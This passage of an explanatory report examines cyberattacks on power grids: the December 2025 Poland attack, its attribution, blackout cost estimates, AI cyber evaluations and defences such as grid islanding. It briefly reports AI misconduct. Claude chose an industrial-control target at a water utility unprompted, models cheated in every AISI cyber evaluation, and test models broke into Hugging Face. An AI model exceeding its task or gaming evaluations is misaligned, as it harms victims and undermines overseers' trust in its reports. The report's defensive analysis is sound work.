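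If the continental grid had 1,000 GW·s of stored energy, an assumption made here only for illustration, the frequency formula gives an initial fall of:

50 × 1.2 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.03 Hz per second

At that rate, frequency would take 40 seconds to fall from 50 to 48.8 Hz if nothing responded. On a British grid with 102 GW·s of inertia, the same loss would make frequency fall by 0.29 Hz per second and reach 48.8 Hz in about four seconds. But NESO holds reserves for a loss of that size.

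The actual loss would probably have been less than 1.2 GW, since that appears to be the sites' full capacity and solar panels produce little in a Polish December. The count of 30 farms was too low, but even twice the capacity, 2.4 GW, would have been within Europe's reserves.

Voltage matters as well as frequency, as the Iberian blackout showed. Thirty farms disconnecting at once could have disturbed voltage on Poland's local networks and overloaded some lines. But most of the country's electricity comes from coal-fired power stations, whose generators control voltage.

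Cyber Daily's *It could happen here* (2026) calls Poland lucky because its coal plants provide plenty of inertia, but Poland also benefits from the inertia of every other country on the continental grid. The article's warning is more relevant to Australia, whose eastern grid has no synchronised neighbours. Josh Hanrahan of Dragos told Cyber Daily that renewables met 51 per cent of that grid's needs in the last quarter of 2025, which leaves fewer coal plants to fall back on. The 1.2 GW would also be a larger share of Australia's eastern grid, which is smaller than the continental one.

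Sources differ on whether the attack in Poland threatened electricity or heating for about 500,000 people. In July 2026, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said that the attack could have left 500,000 citizens without electricity. Zero Day attributes a similar figure to Polish authorities. But CERT Polska's figure of almost half a million is for customers who get heat from the larger plant, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* also describes the threat as a loss of heating. The electricity figure may have come from mistaking heating customers for electricity customers, although the officials could have had an estimate they did not publish.

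The grid can usually replace a lost power station's electricity from elsewhere within seconds, but a district heating network depends on a few local plants. A long loss of heat in one city was therefore a more realistic danger than a national blackout, and in freezing weather it could have killed people. The attackers stopped the turbine at the smaller plant, so the danger was real, even though the grid was never close to collapse.

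The attackers' aim is harder to establish. Gawkowski called the attack a deliberate attempt to cut off power. CERT Polska says the attackers' access created a risk of disruption to generation at the farms. But according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*, Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to operate the equipment or only to disable communications. Dragos added that operating such equipment takes detailed knowledge of how each site uses it.

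### Which Russian agency?

Nearly all investigators blame Russia, but they have disagreed about which agency was responsible. ESET and Dragos pointed, with moderate confidence, to the group behind the Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016, which most researchers call Sandworm and link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Dragos uses the name Electrum for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska instead found links to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which is associated with Centre 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB).

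ESET and CERT Polska relied on different evidence. The Hacker News reports that ESET found similarities between the file-destroying program used in Poland and one that attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. ESET attributes the program used against Ukrainian organisations to Sandworm with high confidence, and knew of no other group that had used such programs against targets in the European Union. CERT Polska found the similarities too general to identify an author. It compared the servers and hijacked network devices used in the attack with those in public reports about Static Tundra, and found that they largely overlapped.

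Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Programmers can copy one another's methods, and groups can share or rent the same servers. Static Tundra also had no publicly known history of destroying equipment, so the attack would be a change in its behaviour.

ESET suggested that the findings could be reconciled if another group did the preparatory work and Sandworm carried out the destruction. Groups often divide work this way, but the explanation does not fully fit CERT Polska's evidence. The servers linked to Static Tundra also played a part in the destructive stage, so ESET's explanation would require the two groups to have shared them or worked closely together.

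Britain and the European Union formally blamed FSB Centre 16 on 13 July 2026 and imposed their first joint cyber sanctions. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU's statement. The attribution carries weight because governments may have had secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot check that intelligence. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such attacks. CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller heat and power plant, although it traced that attack back through one of the wind farms.

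Whether Sandworm or the FSB was responsible makes little difference to how a wind farm should protect itself, but it matters more for judging the threat. If it was Sandworm, a group with ten years' experience of attacking grids disrupted supply less than it did in 2015. If it was the FSB, a second Russian agency has begun to destroy energy equipment.

### Many small sites with the same weaknesses

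An attacker has to reach dozens of farms, rather than one large power station, to remove 1.2 GW of dispersed generation. The 30 Polish farms averaged about 40 MW each, if the capacity figure refers only to them, so losing any one would have had little effect on the grid. But the sites had similar equipment and weaknesses, and CERT Polska found signs that the attackers had at least partly automated the damage. Each additional site therefore took much less effort than the first.

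Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why such sites tend to have weak defences. Owners build them on tight budgets and run them by remote access, and many are too small to fall under rules written for large power stations. Dragos sells protection for such equipment, but CERT Polska's findings support its argument. For example, substations often still had their factory passwords, and where a display computer had a different password, the attackers failed to get in and the computer survived.

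Polish network companies generally require farms to communicate with them over a simple serial link that carries only a limited set of messages. CERT Polska thinks this made it less likely that an attacker could move from a farm into a network company's own control system, from which the attacker might have reached far more of the grid.

The attackers reached the smaller heat and power plant through a gap in that separation. They came in from a wind farm that had no business connection with the plant, but both sites used the same private mobile data network to communicate with the local network company. CERT Polska recommends preventing devices on such networks from contacting one another unless they need to. It also wants plants to trust these networks no more than they trust the internet. It found in a survey that the faulty arrangement was common in Poland, and it believes the same is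 true abroad.

These remedies cost little at one site, but thousands of owners have to apply them, as with Britain's relay settings. Tusk said in January that the government was close to finishing a law with stricter requirements for managing cyber risks and responding to incidents. As with rooftop inverters, a threshold based on the size of each site would miss much of the danger, unless it applied to the combined size of all sites that share a maintenance company or a communications network.

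In August 2026, Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that hackers linked to Iran had stopped a small British power plant for four days. Officials said the attack had not threatened the wider grid. If the report is right, the plant was down for far longer than any customer in Ukraine was without power in 2015, but the grid could easily do without it.

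## Could AI help cause a week-long national blackout?

The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined a far larger attack, one that would cost the American economy $100 billion, and asked how much AI could help to bring it about. GovAI, in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that it would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. This implies a cost of

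$100 billion / (100 million people × 7 days) = $143 per person per day

GovAI calls a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Figures from the 2015 attack in Ukraine support this estimate. The blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours without power, while the 2015 attack caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours, about 12,000 times fewer. Counting two or three people per customer would lower the ratio to around 5,000.

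### Why a week is so long

A grid with intact equipment usually comes back in much less than a week. Spain restored its transmission grid in less than a day despite several failed black starts, and most people affected by the 2003 blackout in North America had power again within two days.

But Spain could draw power from neighbouring grids that were still working. If the whole eastern United States lost power, much of it would have no working neighbour, and operators would also face the surge in demand that follows a long outage. Poor organisation could delay recovery further. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds weak coordination between American agencies even in smaller incidents, and calls for a dedicated operations centre under a lead agency with more authority.

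These difficulties could extend a blackout from hours to days. To keep 100 million people without power for a week, attackers would probably have to do more, and GovAI considers two ways they might. They could physically damage critical equipment that takes a long time to repair, or they could set off a cascade of failures and then keep disrupting the grid while staff try to restore it.

GovAI found no single technical step that blocks either route. The main constraint appears to be organisational. Attackers would have to coordinate many kinds of skilled work against dozens to hundreds of targets, because under the N-1 rule a success at one site achieves little.

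### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical blackout of similar size. In the scenario, malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Investigators never identify the attackers.

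The shortest version of the Lloyd's scenario costs the economy $243 billion over five years, and the most extreme, with 100 damaged generators, costs just over $1 trillion. Insurers pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion. Lloyd's describes the event as improbable but technologically possible, and places it within the one-in-200-year risks that insurers must be able to survive. The absence of such an attack since 2015 is weak evidence for or against that judgement, because an event with a 0.5 per cent chance each year has a 95 per cent chance of not happening in 11 years.

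The attackers in the scenario spend many months preparing, consult power engineers and get into more than 100 control rooms, and protection relays still stop them at 57 per cent of those. The attack therefore seems to require the kind of coordination GovAI emphasises, even though the team is small. Lloyd's concludes that insurers should not treat the threat as unlimited in scale.

The length of the outage is harder to believe than the initial blackout. Lloyd's figures imply that the region uses about 108 GW on average. Even if the 50 damaged generators averaged 500 MW, they would supply only 25 GW, less than a quarter of that. In the scenario, the outage lasts for weeks mainly because companies are afraid to reconnect undamaged generators before they know what destroyed the others. But Spanish and Portuguese operators restarted their grids within a day in 2025, although investigators took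 almost a year to publish a full explanation. A government could also order companies to reconnect. Some of the caution in the scenario is realistic, though, because the Spanish and Portuguese operators had no reason to think that restarting would wreck generators.

### Why the cost estimates differ

Lloyd's converts each partial outage into an equivalent number of days with the whole region dark, so readers can compare its results with GovAI's.

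| Estimate | Person-days without power (millions) | Loss ($ billion) | Loss per person per day ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 700 | 100 | 143 |
| Lloyd's shortest version, lost sales only | 352 | 61 | 173 |
| Lloyd's shortest version, output lost over five years | 352 | 243 | 691 |
| Lloyd's most extreme version, lost sales only | 1,286 | 223 | 173 |
| Lloyd's most extreme version, output lost over five years | 1,286 | 1,024 | 796 |

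The two studies give nearly the same estimate of direct losses. Most of the remaining difference comes from the knock-on effects that Lloyd's adds over five years. Its model assumes that exports from the region stop and that consumption and labour productivity fall by half for as long as the outage lasts. At $700 per person per day, an outage affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion in losses in about a day and a half.

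Even the direct figure is rather high. It comes to about $16 billion a day, roughly the region's normal daily output in 2015, so it makes little allowance for factories that catch up later or shops with their own generators. It is high partly because sales revenue counts some goods more than once.

As a rough check, the estimated cost of the 2003 blackout is compatible with the lower rates in the table. The task force that investigated the blackout cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States, or $100 to $250 for each of the roughly 40 million Americans affected. Most of them were without power for less than two days.

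No past event shows how the daily cost changes after several days, when water, fuel and medicine run short. In Lloyd's model, direct losses stay at $173 however long the outage lasts. Ordinary cost estimates are a poor guide because interruptions of five minutes or less account for two-thirds of the cost of American interruptions. Lloyd's puts the total for all interruptions at around $96 billion a year, so GovAI's catastrophe would cost about as much as a normal year of interruptions but do far more harm to people. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a standard calculator that values a household's outage by what the household would pay to avoid it, which does not measure deaths in hospitals or overheated flats.

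Other studies get much smaller totals because they model smaller or shorter outages. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) puts the loss from an attack on New York State's grid at $2 million to $120 million, at most 2.3 per cent of the state's daily economic output. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a nation-state attack on a large American utility in which about 1 million customers lose power. At 2.5 people per customer and GovAI's daily rate per person, that outage would cost some $360 million a day and take four weeks to reach $10 billion.

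### Which threshold should trigger safeguards?

AI companies use scenarios like these to decide when a model needs stronger protection. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains the method that all the Forum's members have adopted. A company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and adds safeguards once a model has it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the industry's cyber thresholds are seldom based on a specific account of who would attack what. GovAI's study provides such an account and concludes that $100 billion is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at this scenario alone.

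Its reasoning depends on who the attacker is. An AI system that let low-skilled people cut power to 100 million people would probably pose worse dangers in other fields, so a company should already have acted on those dangers. The most capable states may be able to carry out such an attack without AI. Outside a war, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back, and making the attack easier would not necessarily make them more willing.

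GovAI thinks a $10 billion attack is qualitatively easier and may be a more useful threshold. At GovAI's cost per person per day without power, $10 billion equals 70 million person-days, or, for example, 35 million people without power for two days. Attackers could cause that much disruption without destroying any equipment. The Iberian blackout, which was an accident, would have cost up to about $4.6 billion at the same rate. Cyberattacks outside the grid have already reached $10 billion. NotPetya, the destructive software that halted the shipping company Maersk in 2017, cost at least that much according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

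A dollar threshold also has a weakness, because the same blackout can cost five times as much under Lloyd's accounting as under GovAI's. Person-days without power would be a more consistent measure, and engineers could check it against real blackouts.

### Can AI agents do the coordinating?

If skilled labour limits the size of an attack, cheap AI labour could remove that limit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that this is already happening. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still judged that AI could automate parts of a cyberattack but could not carry one out on its own. Within weeks, test results had made that judgement out of date, at least for simulated networks.

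The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks to measure what models can do. One simulates a company's office network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model from the American company Anthropic had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The model got stuck in the office part of a second network, which also includes industrial controls, and did not complete that attack. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

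AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models exceeded that trend. However, the test networks have no defenders, models start with access to them, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI later found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about individual scores.

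OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, makes the strongest claim about well-defended systems. It reports that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many of them and work out how to exploit those flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level, and paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A general cyber threshold therefore triggered expensive safeguards without anyone having to estimate the cost of a blackout, which fits GovAI's expectation that other thresholds would come first.

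There is less evidence from real industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and a city's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work at the utility. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's industrial controls as a valuable target, although the attacker had not asked it to look for one. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that the attempts to get into that system failed. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI had recognised the industrial equipment without being briefed on such systems.

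In a laboratory test, Forescout used Claude to help adapt an existing attack from one industrial controller to another, and accidentally destroyed some hardware. People still had to guide the AI heavily, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* reports that the company's AI agent solved 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 industrial security contest, but contest puzzles have known solutions. In the best-known intrusion by AI agents in 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OT-ISAC found no confirmed involvement of industrial systems.

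Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know which commands would do lasting damage. AI may supply the general engineering knowledge, since models are good at textbook subjects. It is less likely to supply details of how a particular plant is wired and configured. The hardware destroyed in Forescout's laboratory also shows that attackers may be poor at predicting the results of their commands.

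None of this evidence tests the constraint GovAI identified, which is the need to coordinate attacks across many defended sites at once. The December 2025 attacks in Poland reached more than 30 sites with partly automated tools but cut off no customers. Attacking more sites also makes discovery more likely. As an illustration, if each intrusion had a 2 per cent chance of discovery, a campaign against ten sites would stay hidden 82 per cent of the time, and one against 100 sites only 13 per cent. AI can reduce the labour needed for each site much more easily than it can remove this risk of discovery.

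The Center for AI Safety is more alarmed, and compares an AI that could attack critical infrastructure from start to finish to a nuclear weapon. The comparison fits an AI that could attack hundreds of sites at once, but one that could attack only a single water utility would be dangerous on a much smaller scale. The skills are spreading quickly, though. AISI found that models anyone can download trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. It did not predict whether downloadable models would match the jump made by the newest models.

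### AI for defenders

AI's ability to find flaws helps whichever side uses it first, attackers or defenders. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models, and its own engineers have used such models to look for faulty settings on their research platform. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform American defences by detecting attacks, repairing flaws and speeding recovery, but only if government and industry quickly give defenders the tools.

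Some of that has begun. S&P Global describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a single channel for infrastructure operators, the federal government and AI companies to fix flaws before attackers use them. The order also told agencies to help local utilities obtain AI security tools. An association of public power companies has started a federally funded programme to assess its members' defences. Small utilities stand to gain most, because they have few security staff.

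Once a flaw is found, an attacker can use it the same day, but a utility has to test the repair and may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Many of the weaknesses in Poland, such as factory passwords, could be found without AI. There is no public evidence yet that AI has caused a power cut or prevented one that an attacker would otherwise have caused.

Sharing warnings may matter as much as any tool. In the Lloyd's scenario, several companies notice unusual traffic and clean their computers but tell nobody. If each site has the 2 per cent chance of discovery used above, at least one site would notice a 100-site campaign 87 per cent of the time, but this would help the others only if they were warned.

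### Deterrence between states

States have reasons for restraint that criminal groups do not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models a state attacker that wants to be able to cut off a large part of the American grid in a future crisis, but avoids damage that would make retaliation certain. Such deterrence is weakest once a war has begun. It also depends on knowing whom to punish, and experts disagreed about which Russian agency had attacked Poland even after months of investigation. The Council on Foreign Relations describes several plausible attacks short of open conflict and warns that criminals could buy more sophisticated capabilities for ransom attacks.

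McDonnell (2026) reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official told him that the threat was growing. Both restraint by attackers and good defence could explain this record, and it is hard to tell how much each has contributed.

### Splitting the grid before a cascade spreads

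A defender can also deter an attack by making it unlikely to work. In *Weathering the Storm*, published by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton (2026) proposes dividing the American grid into large, pre-planned islands in an emergency. Each would cover several states and follow the boundaries of existing balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand in each area. Once separated, an island would be safe from the swings in power, voltage and frequency that spread a cascade between areas. Stockton is considering a war with China, and hopes that islands able to supply military bases and cities would make China's leaders less confident of success.

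The islands would use existing power stations, so they would be much cheaper than thousands of microgrids, which are small local networks with their own generators. Microgrids are usually too small to include the waterworks that a hospital or base depends on. Stockton argues that uncontrolled cascading failures break a grid into islands anyway, so it is better to choose the boundaries beforehand.

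Islands have serious drawbacks, most of which Stockton acknowledges. They do not stop malicious software from moving between utilities, so an intruder may already be inside one. Utilities can no longer import power when they run short, and California and a few other regions could never supply all their customers alone. Operators there would have to keep critical sites running and leave many other people without power, at some risk to life. A smaller grid is also less stable because it has less inertia.

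The hardest decision is when to separate. If operators wait until a cascade is under way, they may have only seconds to act, and attackers may have corrupted the readings they rely on. Stockton would therefore let the president order separation based on intelligence that an attack is imminent. But the intelligence could come too late, or an enemy could fake the signs of an attack to trick the country into disrupting its own supply. So he suggests a series of orders that begins with preparation and moves to separation as the evidence grows.

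A rough calculation shows how likely a collapse would have to be for the president to justify ordering separation. Suppose an island of 40 million people can supply only 80 per cent of them. At GovAI's rate, separation costs $1.1 billion a day, while a week-long collapse costs $40 billion. If separation reliably prevents the collapse, it is worth ordering when the chance of collapse exceeds about 3 per cent, assuming a false alarm lasts one day, or 20 per cent if it lasts a week. Both figures assume that the island survives on its own, but the separate Texas grid came within minutes of collapse in 2021 with no attacker involved.
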